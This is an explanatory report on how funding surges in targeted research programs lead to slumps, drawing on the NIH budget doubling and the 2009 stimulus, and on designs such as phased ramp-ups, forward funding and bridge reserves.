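# Funding designs meant to soften boom-and-bust cycles in targeted research programs

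## How a funding surge turns into a slump

A boom-bust cycle in research funding starts with a surge, in which spending on one area grows much faster than before, and ends with a stall or cut that strands the people and facilities the surge added. Targeted research programs, in which a government or foundation sets money aside for one problem or field instead of supporting science in general, are exposed to the cycle because campaigns for a cause tend to win their money all at once. The United States has had several surges. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, mention the federal spending that followed Sputnik, the Apollo program and the War on Cancer. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum dates the most recent full cycle to 1998–2008, when the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of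 biomedical research, doubled and then abruptly stalled.

Funders and economists have proposed several ways to soften boom-and-bust cycles: slower ramp-ups, different schedules for paying grants, reserves, steady growth targets, programs with a fixed end date, endowments, and limits on what universities can charge for buildings and salaries. AI safety research could face the same problem, because the field is small and large new budgets could change its size quickly. This research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure and reduce the harm they could do. But most of the evidence on funding cycles comes from US biomedicine, especially the doubling of the NIH budget, so anyone applying it to another field has to justify each step.

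### The stock and the flow

A slump does not require a cut. Freeman and Van Reenen, economists at Harvard and the London School of Economics, show why with an equation from the theory of business investment:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − d) × K(t−1)

A firm that wants more machines invests heavily until it has them, then cuts investment sharply because it only has to replace those that wear out. Economists use this "accelerator" model to explain why investment swings more than consumption over the business cycle. In research, the budget roughly sets how large K(t), the number of scientists active in year t, can be. Newcomers' prospects depend on I(t), the number who enter research that year. I(t) depends on how fast K is changing and on d, the share of scientists who leave each year, for retirement or any other reason.

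A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% of them each year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. A funder that wants 1,300 researchers within three years would need to expand the field by 100 a year.

| Year | Leave | Enter | Active at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 55 | 155 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 60 | 160 | 1,300 |
| 4 and after | 65 | 65 | 1,300 |

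Openings fall by 59% in year 4, even though nobody has lost a job and the funder is paying for more researchers than ever. A student who chose the field in year 1, when it was taking in 150 people, finishes a doctorate in time to compete for 65 places. If graduate programs keep producing 160 candidates a year, 95 of them will find no place in the field each year until students stop entering it.

The size of the drop depends on the field's growth rate, g, and the share of researchers who leave each year, d. When growth stops, openings fall to d(1 + g)/(g + d) of their previous level. The drop is larger when growth has been faster or when fewer researchers leave. If 10% of researchers left each year instead of 5%, the same last year of growth would end in a drop of about 41%, because replacing leavers would already have made up more of the hiring.

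This crude model treats researchers as interchangeable and ties their number to the budget, whereas a real funder can keep more people by giving smaller grants. It also omits the disruption from hiring and building during fast growth. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that this disruption increases more than proportionally with the pace of growth.

### The NIH doubling, 1998 to 2003

In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double NIH spending over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. The budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, which was real growth of 66% after adjusting for inflation in biomedical research costs with the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index (BRDPI). The budget then grew 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and stayed flat in 2006 and 2007. Costs kept rising, so real spending fell 10.9% between 2004 and 2007 by the same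 index.

If the field of 1,300 in the worked example had to shrink by the same 10.9% over three years, in equal steps, it would have room for only 13 to 18 newcomers a year, compared with 50 before the surge.

NIH did not pass on the whole loss in that way, but its grant figures moved in the same direction. The table gives Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for new R01 proposals, not renewals. The R01 is the standard NIH grant to an individual scientist and a team.

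| Year | New R01 proposals | Awards | Success rate | Success rate at first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% |

From 2003 to 2006, awards fell by 20% and submissions rose by 18%. Had submissions stayed at their 2003 level, the success rate would have been about 19.3% in 2006, so fewer awards account for nearly five points of the fall in the success rate and extra applications for the other three. NIH slides from the period attribute about 80% of the drop to higher demand. The estimates differ partly because they count different grants. Across all research project grants, a broader class that includes the R01, awards fell by about 8% between 2003 and 2005 while applications rose by 24%.

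The best support for the stock-and-flow account is that the number of applicants kept growing after the doubling ended. NIH (2006) counted 19,744 applicants for research project grants in 1998, 26,583 in 2003 and 31,791 in 2005. The pool grew by about 6,800 during the five years of the doubling and by another 5,200 in the next two. In *NIH in the Post Doubling Era*, published in *Science*, Elias Zerhouni (2006), then director of NIH, explained that universities had responded to the call for more research by expanding, and that new laboratories take years to build and new scientists years to train. He cited an estimate that institutions' commitments to new research buildings came to $3.2 billion in the eight years before 1998 and $15 billion in the ten years from 1998 on.

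The pool still held around 32,000 applicants in 2011, according to NIH figures reported in Luiggi's *Too Many Applicants, Not Enough Money*. Jeremy Berg, who directed one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, finds the same pattern over a longer period in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (2026). He shows that applications tend to jump a year or two after budget growth slows. The success rate fell from above 30% to about 20% within a couple of years of the doubling and has stayed close to that level since, even though the real budget has climbed back almost to its 2003 peak.

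The doubling raised funding for a whole branch of science, and NIH left most of the choice of topics to applicants. Only about 8% of R01 money went to applications answering calls that set funds aside for a stated purpose. The narrower field of a targeted program can fill up faster, because researchers already trained in neighboring fields can move in. Applications to the National Cancer Institute rose 46% in five years while those to other NIH institutes barely changed, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCAB asks for help from administration as NCI deals with deluge* (2019). Institute officials attributed the rise largely to scientists switching their research focus to cancer, as Ong (2019) reported in *LOWY*. When researchers switch fields, I in the equation can rise before anyone finishes a doctorate. Switchers may also find it easier to leave than people trained only in that field, which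 would shorten the slump, but the cancer figures cannot show whether this happens.

### Why applications rose as awards fell

A lower chance of winning ought to discourage applicants. Freeman and Van Reenen explain why it can do the opposite with a small model in their Appendix B. A researcher can submit no proposal, one or two, but can accept only one award. Each proposal costs c to prepare and wins with probability p, and an award is worth V. One proposal therefore has an expected value of pV − c. Two proposals win at least one award with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which gives [1 − (1 − p)²]V − 2c. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the value of the extra proposal:

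p(1 − p)V − c

The factor p(1 − p) is the chance that the first proposal fails and the extra one succeeds, the only case in which the extra one makes a difference.

Now let an award be worth ten times the cost of applying. A first proposal pays if p is above 10%. A second pays if p(1 − p) is above one tenth, which holds for any p between about 11% and 89%. Below that band a researcher applies once or gives up, and above it the first proposal is so likely to win that the second is wasted effort. (If the award were worth less than four times the cost, nobody would apply twice, since p(1 − p) never exceeds a quarter.)

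Suppose an award is worth ten times c, the cost of writing a proposal, and a cut in awards lowers a leading scientist's chance of success on each proposal from 92% to 70%. A second proposal helps her only if the first fails, so its average return rises from 0.7c to 2.1c, and she now writes it. A marginal applicant whose chance falls from 12% to 9% drops out. The total number of proposals can therefore rise or fall. Freeman and Van Reenen claim only that, under conditions they think reasonable for the years after the doubling, a larger share of those who still apply will apply twice.

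This probably explains the smaller part of what happened at NIH. In the paper's appendix tables, the number of people applying for R01-type grants rose by about 15% between 2003 and 2006 and applications rose by about 18%, so proposals per applicant increased only from 1.23 to 1.27. Zerhouni reports a larger increase for all research project grants, from 1.2 to 1.4, but he too attributes the growth in demand mainly to new applicants. The model alone implies that fewer people apply when awards fall, so the extra applicants have to come from the pool of researchers that the boom built up.

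Yearly counts can include the same applicant more than once, since someone who fails in 2004 and tries again in 2005 appears in both years. Counting over longer periods mostly removes that problem, and the growth in applicants remains. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* compares the five years ending in 2003 with the five ending in 2015. Applicants rose from about 60,000 to nearly 90,000, while the number who won any funding stayed at about 27,500.

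The two-bid model fits the National Science Foundation (NSF) better. Between 1997 and 2006, NSF raised its average award by 72% and the number of awards by only 13%, partly in the hope that scientists would write fewer proposals. In the model, a larger award V widens the range in which a second proposal is worth submitting. The funding rate fell from 30% to 21%, and successful applicants submitted 2.2 proposals per award, up from 1.7. Each additional proposal also needs reviewers, who are busy writing proposals themselves.

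### Who bears the cost

Graduate students and postdocs (researchers with a doctorate in temporary posts) do most of the hands-on work in a biomedical laboratory, so a laboratory with new money hires them first. Freeman and Van Reenen find that postdoc numbers rose quickly during the doubling while the number of principal investigators, the scientists who lead laboratories, hardly changed. Many of the newcomers came from abroad because foreign universities had already trained them. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research.

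A backlog of postdocs formed during the boom, before funding tightened. Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, compared US-trained biomedical postdocs with postdocs in other fields, using national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003. Relative to the other fields, biomedical postdocs stayed about six months longer in their latest position once the budget doubling was under way, and their papers per person did not change significantly. The extra stay was about eight months among US citizens, but permanent residents published more without staying significantly longer. The study counts papers without adjusting for quality, but it suggests that part of the extra money paid for postdocs to wait.

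New investigators, the scientists seeking a first grant of their own, had lower odds than established scientists to begin with, but their awards did not fall much faster. From 2003 to 2006, awards to first-time R01 applicants dropped by about 20% and those to previously funded applicants by about 18%. NIH was deliberately protecting newcomers, for instance by letting institutes fund them at scores that would not have won an established scientist a grant. The pattern was similar in the recent squeeze, when 28% fewer early-stage investigators won R01-type grants in 2025 than in 2023, against 29% fewer established ones (NIH, 2026). These figures leave out the heavier burden on young scientists. An established scientist who loses one grant may have another, or tenure, while a postdoc who never gets a faculty post is not counted among the rejected applicants.

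Some people trained during the boom did well outside universities. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed a prestigious group who began their fellowships in 1992–94, and more of them ended up in industry than in tenured research posts at universities. Biotechnology companies were growing at the same time as the NIH budget. A slump would probably be harder on researchers in a field without a similar industry to hire them.

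It is much harder to establish whether a gentler rise would have produced more science. Freeman and Van Reenen cite evidence that US biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate after 1999, and that narrowly winning an NIH grant, rather than narrowly missing one, had only a small effect on a scientist's output. But they concede that, without knowing what would have happened otherwise, they cannot rule out that the money produced more and better science. In a shorter version of the paper, *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology, they say only that the data are consistent with a gradual buildup having done more. Hur and colleagues have a comparison group, but it lets them compare a surge with no surge, not a fast rise with a slow one. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, judges the effects "mixed, at best" and admits that counterfactuals are difficult. The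 aftermath is well documented, but the claim that steadier growth would have been better rests mainly on the model and its assumption about the cost of growing fast.

### Where a design can act

A funder can intervene at six points between the surge and the slump. The first is the speed of growth, the g in the formula for the drop in openings.

Multi-year grants also contribute to a slump because they commit future budgets. In 2006, more than 80% of NIH's budget was already committed to ongoing projects, which left little for new ones. A change in the payment schedule can also produce a slump by itself. In fiscal year 2025, NIH's total spending on outside grants rose by 0.4%, yet NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) records 20.5% fewer new and renewed research project grants, 12.9% more applications, and a success rate that fell from 18.5% to 13.0%. NIH attributes the drop in awards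 partly to paying for more grants in advance, which uses current funds for future years' work.

The predictability of funding matters as well as the amount. A 2006 commentary, UCSF's *NIH wrongly blamed for reduced success rate of grant applications*, argued that the doubling of the NIH budget needed to be followed by a gradual return to customary increases, and that the hoped-for "soft landing" never came. More recently, Congress kept the NIH budget about level, but NIH committed its fiscal year 2025 money roughly 44 days later than its 2021–2024 average, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). Universities use past patterns of awards to plan bridge support and new hires, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), so late or erratic funding does damage even when the yearly total holds steady.

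A fourth chance to soften the cycle is in how a program ends. It can end on a date everyone knows, with someone lined up to take over the costs, or when the money runs out. A fifth chance is in the choice of funding source. Congress votes NIH's budget a year at a time, whereas an endowment can keep paying through a bad year.

Finally, universities that use grants to recover building costs and pay salaries gain from expanding for as long as a boom lasts. *The Biomedical Workforce in the US* describes the result as a system of positive feedbacks and concludes that any fix has to change the universities' incentives. It considers such a change unlikely as long as Congress and the faculty get what they want.

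## Phased ramp-ups

The simplest way to soften a boom-bust cycle is to grow more slowly. In a phased ramp-up, a funder sets a target size for a program and approaches it in yearly steps, which makes the later slump smaller. Supporters also claim that phased growth costs less, even for a funder who could pay for the larger field indefinitely.

### The cost of growing quickly

Every expansion has adjustment costs, which are separate from the costs of running at the new size. Laboratories have to recruit and train people, buy equipment and cope with disruption. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that building five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as building one. Economists call costs convex when they rise faster than the size of the change.

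The usual convex curve is a quadratic. Suppose that adding n researchers in one year costs n² units, so that one unit is the cost of adjusting to a single newcomer. A funder who wants N more researchers and adds them in T equal steps pays

T × (N/T)² = N²/T

If the cost of adding researchers in a given year is the square of the number added, adding 300 costs 90,000 units in a single year, 30,000 in three yearly steps of 100, and 9,000 in ten steps of 30. Smaller steps cost less because the cost per person rises with the number added that year, from 30 units each for 30 people to 100 units each for 100. Uneven steps also cost more than even ones for the same total, so adding 40 people one year and 20 the next costs 2,000 units, while adding 30 in both years costs 1,800.

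Slower growth also makes the later drop in openings smaller. In the example field of 1,000 researchers, openings fall by 59% after three years of adding 100 researchers a year, but by about 30%, from 94 to 65, after ten years of adding 30 a year.

A phased ramp-up saves on adjustment costs only if those costs are convex, meaning that each additional newcomer in a given year costs more to absorb than the last. If each newcomer costs the same to absorb however many arrive, 300 of them cost as much over ten years as over one, and slowing down only delays their work. There is little evidence on whether the costs are convex. Freeman and Van Reenen cite studies of companies that found higher adjustment costs for research and development than for other kinds of investment, but high costs need not be convex, and findings from companies may not apply to universities. Many economic models simply assume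 that adjustment costs are quadratic.

There is more direct evidence on another cost, that of persuading scientists to change topic. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied NIH competitions that each set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as pediatric brain tumors. He used who applied, and how far their earlier work was from the subject, to infer how much money scientists would want in return for switching. To change direction by 30%, a shift he often saw in the data, a scientist would have to expect about $4 million, much more than NIH pays under any of its common grants.

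The cost of drawing scientists into a targeted program depends on how far they have to move from their current research, and may have little to do with how quickly the field grows. A program first attracts scientists who already work close to its subject. Later recruits have to come from more distant fields, so they cost more whether they arrive in year two or year ten. A slow ramp-up avoids that expense only if the funder uses the extra time to train new people. The expense may be worth paying anyway, because *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) finds that more productive scientists appear to pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for it.

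Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the program's aims, but both effects faded after four to five years. So some scientists whom a targeted program attracts from neighboring fields probably return when their grants end. That would shorten a slump but also undo part of what the funder paid for.

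### When a surge is the better choice

In an endnote, Freeman and Van Reenen concede that a sudden jump would be best if the costs of expansion were mainly fixed and irreversible. A fixed cost is the same whatever the size of the step, and an irreversible one cannot be recovered. A new building is nearly both. Suppose each year of expansion adds a flat 5,000 units to the quadratic cost. Ten steps then cost 59,000 units, three steps cost 45,000, and the cheapest plan is four steps at 42,500. If the flat cost were the only cost, one step would always be cheapest.

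Freeman and Van Reenen doubt that this describes science well, especially at the aggregate level. A new building is a large one-time investment for one laboratory, but such investments average out over hundreds of laboratories. They average out less in a field that has only four or five laboratories or relies on a single shared facility, so their argument is weaker for a small targeted program than for all of biomedicine.

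In the same endnote, they acknowledge that their analysis ignores any gain from having results early, beyond the ordinary discounting of future benefits. For example, early findings can make later research more productive. They argue that such gains must eventually diminish, so rising adjustment costs are decisive at the margin. The worked example can show how much the size of these gains matters.

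Over ten years, hiring in three steps of 100 gives the field 1,050 more researcher-years than hiring in ten steps of 30, and costs 21,000 units more. The faster path is therefore worth the extra cost if a researcher-year is worth more than 20 units after salary. The table compares several paths at that value, counting the researcher-years lost relative to hiring everyone in the first year.

| Path to 300 more researchers | Adjustment cost | Researcher-years lost | Total cost at 20 units per lost year |
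|---|---|---|---|
| All in one year | 90,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Three steps of 100 | 30,000 | 300 | 36,000 |
| Six steps of 50 | 15,000 | 750 | 30,000 |
| Ten steps of 30 | 9,000 | 1,350 | 36,000 |
| 75, 65, 55, 45, 35, 25 | 16,750 | 575 | 28,250 |

The best of these paths starts fast and tapers. Someone who joins early works for longer, so it is worth paying more to recruit them, and the ideal increase shrinks by a constant number each year. Tapering also makes the end of growth less abrupt, because students can see the number of openings falling several years beforehand. Openings in the example field, including replacements for people who leave, fall from 125 in the first year to 119, 112, 105, 97 and 89, and then settle at 65.

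The best ramp-up changes again if research has no value after year five because the decision it could have informed has passed. Someone who joins in year one contributes five years of useful work, while someone who joins in year four contributes two. Each year, the funder should add people until the cost of absorbing one more equals the value of the work that person can do before the deadline. If a year of work is worth 20 units, the funder should add 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 researchers in successive years, for a total of 150 instead of 300. Reaching 300 this way makes sense only if a year of work is worth 40 units.

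A deadline therefore always favors hiring early, but it justifies a large surge only when work done before the date is worth far more than ordinary research. Spending-schedule models for AI safety depend heavily on the estimate of that difference in value.

### Money with a two-year limit

A deadline for spending money, unlike a deadline for getting results, can rush research that would have been just as useful later. The clearest example is the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act (ARRA), the stimulus package that Congress passed in February 2009. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim 2014) explains that the act gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of around $25–30 billion. Congress wanted jobs as well as science and told agencies to start spending as quickly as possible.

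About $9 billion of the money went out as grants, which NIH broke down as follows.

| Use of the grant money | Awards | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New applications to calls written for the stimulus | 2,059 | $2.71 billion |
| Applications NIH had already reviewed but could not afford | 4,497 | $1.73 billion |
| Continuation payments, almost all in 2010 | 4,962 | $2.31 billion |
| Administrative supplements to existing grants | 8,222 | $1.93 billion |
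| Revisions of existing grants, and summer jobs | 1,841 | $0.3 billion |

The new calls caused the most trouble. NIH had planned to spend at least $200 million on 200 or more Challenge Grants for research in 15 broad priority areas. It received more than 20,000 applications. NIH doubled the money and made 892 awards, but the success rate was still only about 4%. The funding came to about $20,000 per application, so a team that spent several weeks on a proposal could easily have used up much of that amount.

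The Center for Scientific Review, which organizes most of NIH's peer review, also needed more reviewers. According to its *Challenge Grant Applications Challenge CSR* (2009), it normally handled 16,000 applications a round with about 8,000 reviewers. That spring it expected about 40,000 applications and 28,000 reviewers, or two and a half times the usual number of applications and three and a half times the usual number of reviewers. It also had to review the Challenge Grants in half the usual time. The larger increase in reviewers is consistent with a convex cost, although part of the difference came from the two-stage review procedure used for the Challenge Grants.

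Universities also had extra costs. Emory University attracted more than $55 million in stimulus grants and hired a manager and three accountants to handle the requirements, according to The Scientist's *Stimulus funds harbor hidden costs*. Emory had to report quarterly instead of annually, and it spent $14,000–15,000 per million dollars of grants, or about $800,000 in total, beyond what the government's cap on overhead allowed it to recover. These costs came from the reporting rules that Congress attached to the money, and a funder could spend quickly without imposing such rules.

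The time limit also ruled out most clinical trials, according to The Rheumatologist. Michael Holers, head of rheumatology at the University of Colorado in Denver, said in the article that nobody in his department had decided to take part directly. He suspected that the reasons included the scope of the grants, the time needed to write a proposal and the poor odds of winning one.

The stimulus offers an unusually good test of whether the resulting research was worse, because NIH had already reviewed thousands of proposals that it judged worthy but could not afford. The stimulus paid for 4,497 of them. Park and colleagues compared such projects with those that NIH had funded from its regular budget. The stimulus projects had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce an article in the top 5% by citations, but they were no more likely to produce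 no publications. The gap almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for visible features of the projects, such as team size, recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants.

The comparison measures how fast quality drops as a funder moves down its ranked list, which a funder needs to know before expanding. The drop was modest for NIH in 2009. The comparison provides little evidence about how much rushing harms quality, because these proposals had been through ordinary review before the stimulus existed. The Challenge Grants would be a better test of that, but the comparison excludes them.

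At one NIH institute the drop was too small to detect. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) used stimulus money to fund R01 proposals that had missed its usual cutoff, and cut projects planned for four or five years to two. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation Impact of NHLBI R01 Grants*, found that these grants did as well as ordinary ones on citation impact per million dollars (2.15 versus 2.03). Nobody can know what the missing two or three years of each project would have produced. Citations are also a narrow measure, although NIH officials told GAO, the congressional audit office, that they track their research's scientific impact mainly through publications.

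The most favorable account of the stimulus comes from Dana Goldman, an NIH grantee, and Bob Kocher, who worked on economic policy in the White House when the money was distributed. They wrote *Patients Win When NIH Swings for the Fences*, a USC Schaeffer Center opinion piece, to oppose a proposed 40% cut to NIH. They argue that the stimulus money largely went to additional R01 grants and led to a boom in biotech funding over the next decade. They acknowledge that many of the grants failed, but say many others changed the outlook for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and obesity.

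NIH's accounts do not support the claim about R01s. About 30% of the grant money went to the special calls, which were almost entirely for awards other than R01s, and another 25% went to supplements and revisions of existing grants. That leaves at most 45% for additional R01s. Goldman and Kocher also give no comparison that separates the stimulus's effect on biotech from the effects of other events that decade.

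A better argument for the stimulus is that the field could use the money right away. The earlier NIH doubling had produced more researchers than the budget could support, so the stimulus went to people who already had laboratories and proposals that had passed review. The National Science Foundation was in a similar position in 2006, when it turned down highly rated proposals worth $2 billion, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. The stimulus therefore shows that a funder can quickly increase spending in a field with unused capacity. It is much weaker evidence about building a new field, which has no backlog of good proposals.

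### Ways to build a ramp

A funder can start by limiting growth to a fixed percentage a year. The American Competitiveness Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in 2006, was a plan of this kind. It aimed to double the research budgets of several physical-science agencies over ten years, which takes growth of about 7% a year, compared with about 15% for a five-year doubling. Slower growth reduces the drop in job openings when a doubling stops, but doesn't prevent it. If the number of researchers grows in line with the budget and 5% leave each year, openings fall by 56% after a ten-year doubling and by 71% after a five-year one. Lowering the growth limit each year would work better than keeping it constant, for the same reason that the tapered path did better in the worked example.

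Nobody has established what the ceiling should be. SSTI, an organization that follows innovation policy, reported that Freeman and Van Reenen argued in a 2008 conference talk for spreading the NIH increase over 30 years, but their published chapter gives no number of years. Slow plans also depend on lasting political support. Congress authorized the first increases under the initiative and then did not appropriate most of the money. A ten-year ramp-up needs ten favorable budgets in a row, so supporters of a cause may reasonably prefer to take a large sum while it is available.

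Staged tranches make each increase depend on how the last one went. The US Small Business Innovation Research program does this for individual projects. A company first wins a Phase I award to test an idea, which is small enough that the funder can take more chances, and can then compete for a larger Phase II award. Gowder summarizes a study comparing 19 Phase I awards that NIH added with stimulus money to 479 it had already funded from the same competitions. The 479 did about as well or slightly better, although 19 is too small a sample to reveal a small difference.

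The same idea could apply to a whole program. A funder might promise $20 million for the first year, plan to reach $50 million by the fourth, and release each additional $10 million only after grantees have filled nine in ten of the posts from the previous step. A hiring target alone rewards laboratories for filling posts with whoever is available, so the funder would need a second condition, such as outside reviewers rating the newest projects about as highly as the earlier ones. If grantees miss the targets, the funder should hold the budget at its current level, because cutting it would create the slump that phasing is meant to prevent.

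Planning grants come before the main funding and pay groups to work out how they would use it. NIH made some even during the stimulus. It reports six awards, averaging about $500,000, for planning community-based research on health disparities, and five slightly larger awards for planning exploratory research centers. Its large-scale Grand Opportunity grants averaged about $1.7 million. Planning grants let a funder find out which groups can recruit a team before it commits to paying for one, but they take time, and a group that has planned a center will expect funding for it.

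Fellowships can add people before the large grants arrive. The National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowships support individual students, and Freeman and Van Reenen report that young people respond strongly to them but would be unlikely to apply in the same numbers for awards paid 20 years later. This makes fellowships an effective but risky way to start a ramp, because students who respond to money now may give too little weight to the number of jobs there will be when they finish. A funder should set the number of fellowships by the openings it expects to support at the end of the ramp, plus some allowance for people who will leave for industry.

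A funder that needs to move quickly can also help established scientists change fields, which is faster than training new ones. Myers knows of no grant explicitly meant to let a scientist refocus a laboratory. NIH's stimulus program came close with 15 short mentored awards, averaging about $104,000, for mid-career and senior researchers in basic behavioral and social science. That average is far below his estimate of $4 million for a 30% change of direction, so such awards would probably attract people who already wanted to move.

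### Signs that money is outrunning the field

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field can spend in a given time before the quality of its work falls sharply. A funder cannot observe it directly, so it has to watch for signs that the program has exceeded that capacity.

The most useful measure for pacing a ramp-up is the quality of the lowest-ranked project funded. When the stimulus arrived, NHLBI extended its R01 funding from about the 15th percentile of applications to the 25th, and to the 35th for early-career scientists. But a percentile only ranks a proposal against others, so if a surge attracts many weak applications, the 25th percentile can include worse work than before. Reviewers' absolute scores are a better guide, particularly if the funder includes a few older proposals in each round to check that standards have not changed.

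The number of applications is a poor guide to how much more funding a field can use, because it measures how much people want the money. The more than 20,000 applications for Challenge Grants mostly reflected a large prize that nearly anyone in biomedicine could try for. A funder learns more from the number of proposals that reviewers rate highly and that come from groups that don't already have enough money.

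An expanding program should also check whether its money is reaching new people. Administrative supplements to existing grants made up 38% of the stimulus awards by number. Park and colleagues found that projects that had gone unfunded until the stimulus were more likely than ordinarily funded ones to have an investigator with past NIH grants. Supplements are a sensible way to spend money within two years, but a program that keeps expanding through them adds little capacity.

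Freeman and Van Reenen point out that if the supply of trained scientists cannot grow quickly, new money raises salaries before it buys more research. They contrast the surge after Sputnik, when most scientists and engineers in the US came from within the country and salaries rose sharply, with the present, when recruits from abroad make the supply more flexible. A targeted program should compare its payroll growth with its headcount growth each year. If payroll rises by 20% and headcount by 5%, most of the extra money is going to existing staff.

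The slowest sign to appear is whether researchers stay in the field. The effects Myers measured faded after four to five years, so a count of researchers in the second year of a ramp will overstate how much the field has grown. Funders can record how many of each year's newcomers still work on the subject five years later, but by then a fast ramp will be over.

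## Grant payment schedules and bridge reserves

A program can grow slowly and still slump if it has already committed its later budgets. Research grants usually last several years, and most public funders pay for them a year at a time, so each new award commits money the funder does not yet have. These out-year commitments limit how many grants the funder can start later.

NIH grants often run for four or five years, but NIH has traditionally paid for about 12 months at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). It then checks progress and releases the next installment without making the researcher compete again. NIH has no legal obligation to pay for the later years, but Berg reports that it does so 98–99% of the time. In his simplified model, where every grant lasts four years, existing grants take up about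 three-quarters of the year's grant money before the fiscal year begins.

### How a surge echoes

An agency with an annual budget of $1 billion could support 1,000 five-year grants of $1 million a year at once. Each year, 200 grants would end and 200 new ones would replace them, while the other 800 would use 80% of the budget.

Now suppose Congress doubles the budget in a single year. The agency owes $800 million on old grants and has $2,000 million to spend, so it makes 1,200 new grants. A year later it owes $1,800 million and has room for only 200. It makes 200 a year for four years, until the 1,200 grants all end together and it can make 1,200 again. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

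new grants = grants that end this year + (budget increase ÷ yearly cost of a grant)

The table applies the formula to different ways of reaching $2,000 million.

| Budget doubles in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1,200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Three equal steps | 533 | 533 | 533 | 200 | 200 | 533 |
| Five equal steps | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
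| Ten equal steps | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

A ramp at least as long as the grant term avoids the deepest trough, because the grants from the ramp's first year are ending by the time growth stops, and their money pays for new ones. A seven-year ramp still leaves a wave because seven is not a multiple of the five-year grant term. New grants rise from 343 to 486 a year and then fall back by 29%, compared with a fall of 83% after the one-year doubling.

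A funder that has to take the money all at once can get a similar result by varying the length of its first grants. Of the 1,200 grants in year 1, it could make 200 each for one, two, three and four years, and 400 for the full five. Some grants then end every year, so the funder can make 400 new five-year grants each year from year 2 onward. Researchers with the shortest grants, however, have to start writing their next proposal almost immediately.

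Commitments to existing grants also magnify the effect of budget cuts on new awards. When the agency has grown to $2,000 million with 400 new grants a year, a 1% cut is $20 million. If the agency keeps its promises to existing grantees, that whole amount comes out of new awards, which fall by 5%.

This helps explain why the NIH doubling ended badly even though it took five years, longer than many of the grants it paid for. The ramp was long enough, but the real budget then fell by 10.9% in three years. Under such a cut, the example agency would have to make about 18% fewer new grants in each of those years. New R01 awards at NIH fell by 20% between 2003 and 2006. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the years differ slightly and NIH had other commitments. Berg notes that many institutes started large team projects, often worth several million dollars each, from the middle of the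 doubling.

An agency can spread a cut more widely by trimming the grants it has already made. Freeman and Van Reenen report that NIH reduced continuing grants by 2.35% in 2006 and used the savings for awards to new researchers. The example agency, with $1,600 million of commitments, could make 38 more new grants this way, an increase of about 9%. The money would come from existing laboratories, whose costs would still be rising.

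Berg's model gives some evidence that commitments matter outside worked examples. He subtracts promised payments from each year's appropriation, raises the average grant with inflation, and predicts the number of applications from the previous two years' budgets. The predicted success rates correlate at 0.83 with the real ones and reproduce the sharp fall after the doubling. However, he fitted the application part of the model to the same history that it predicts, and it has forecast a large rise in applications since 2022 that did not happen.

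### Paying for whole grants at the start

A funder can avoid out-year commitments by setting aside the full cost of a grant in the year it makes the award. NIH calls this multiyear funding, and others call it forward funding. Once the switch is complete, later budgets don't have to cover earlier awards, but the switch itself is expensive.

Suppose the example agency, still on a flat budget of $1,000 million, decides to pay each new grant its full $5 million at the start. It also has to finish paying for the old grants.

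| Year | Owed on old grants | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $800 million | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1 | $800 million | 40 | 840 |
| 2 | $600 million | 80 | 720 |
| 3 | $400 million | 120 | 640 |
| 4 | $200 million | 160 | 600 |
| 5 | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| 9 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

The agency makes 400 fewer grants over four years than it otherwise would have. At $5 million each, those grants would have totaled $2,000 million, exactly what the agency owed for future years at the start. In effect, it pays off those commitments by funding less research. The amount of research under way falls by 40% and does not recover until the ninth year, even though the agency commits its full budget every year and Congress makes no cuts.

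In return, grantees get protection against later cuts. If the budget falls by 20%, an agency that pays in yearly installments has no money for new grants that year, and the gap returns every five years. An agency that pays up front makes 160 new grants a year instead of 200. If the budget falls by 30%, the agency paying installments has to break its promise to 100 existing grantees, while the agency paying up front makes 140 new grants and doesn't have to cut existing ones.

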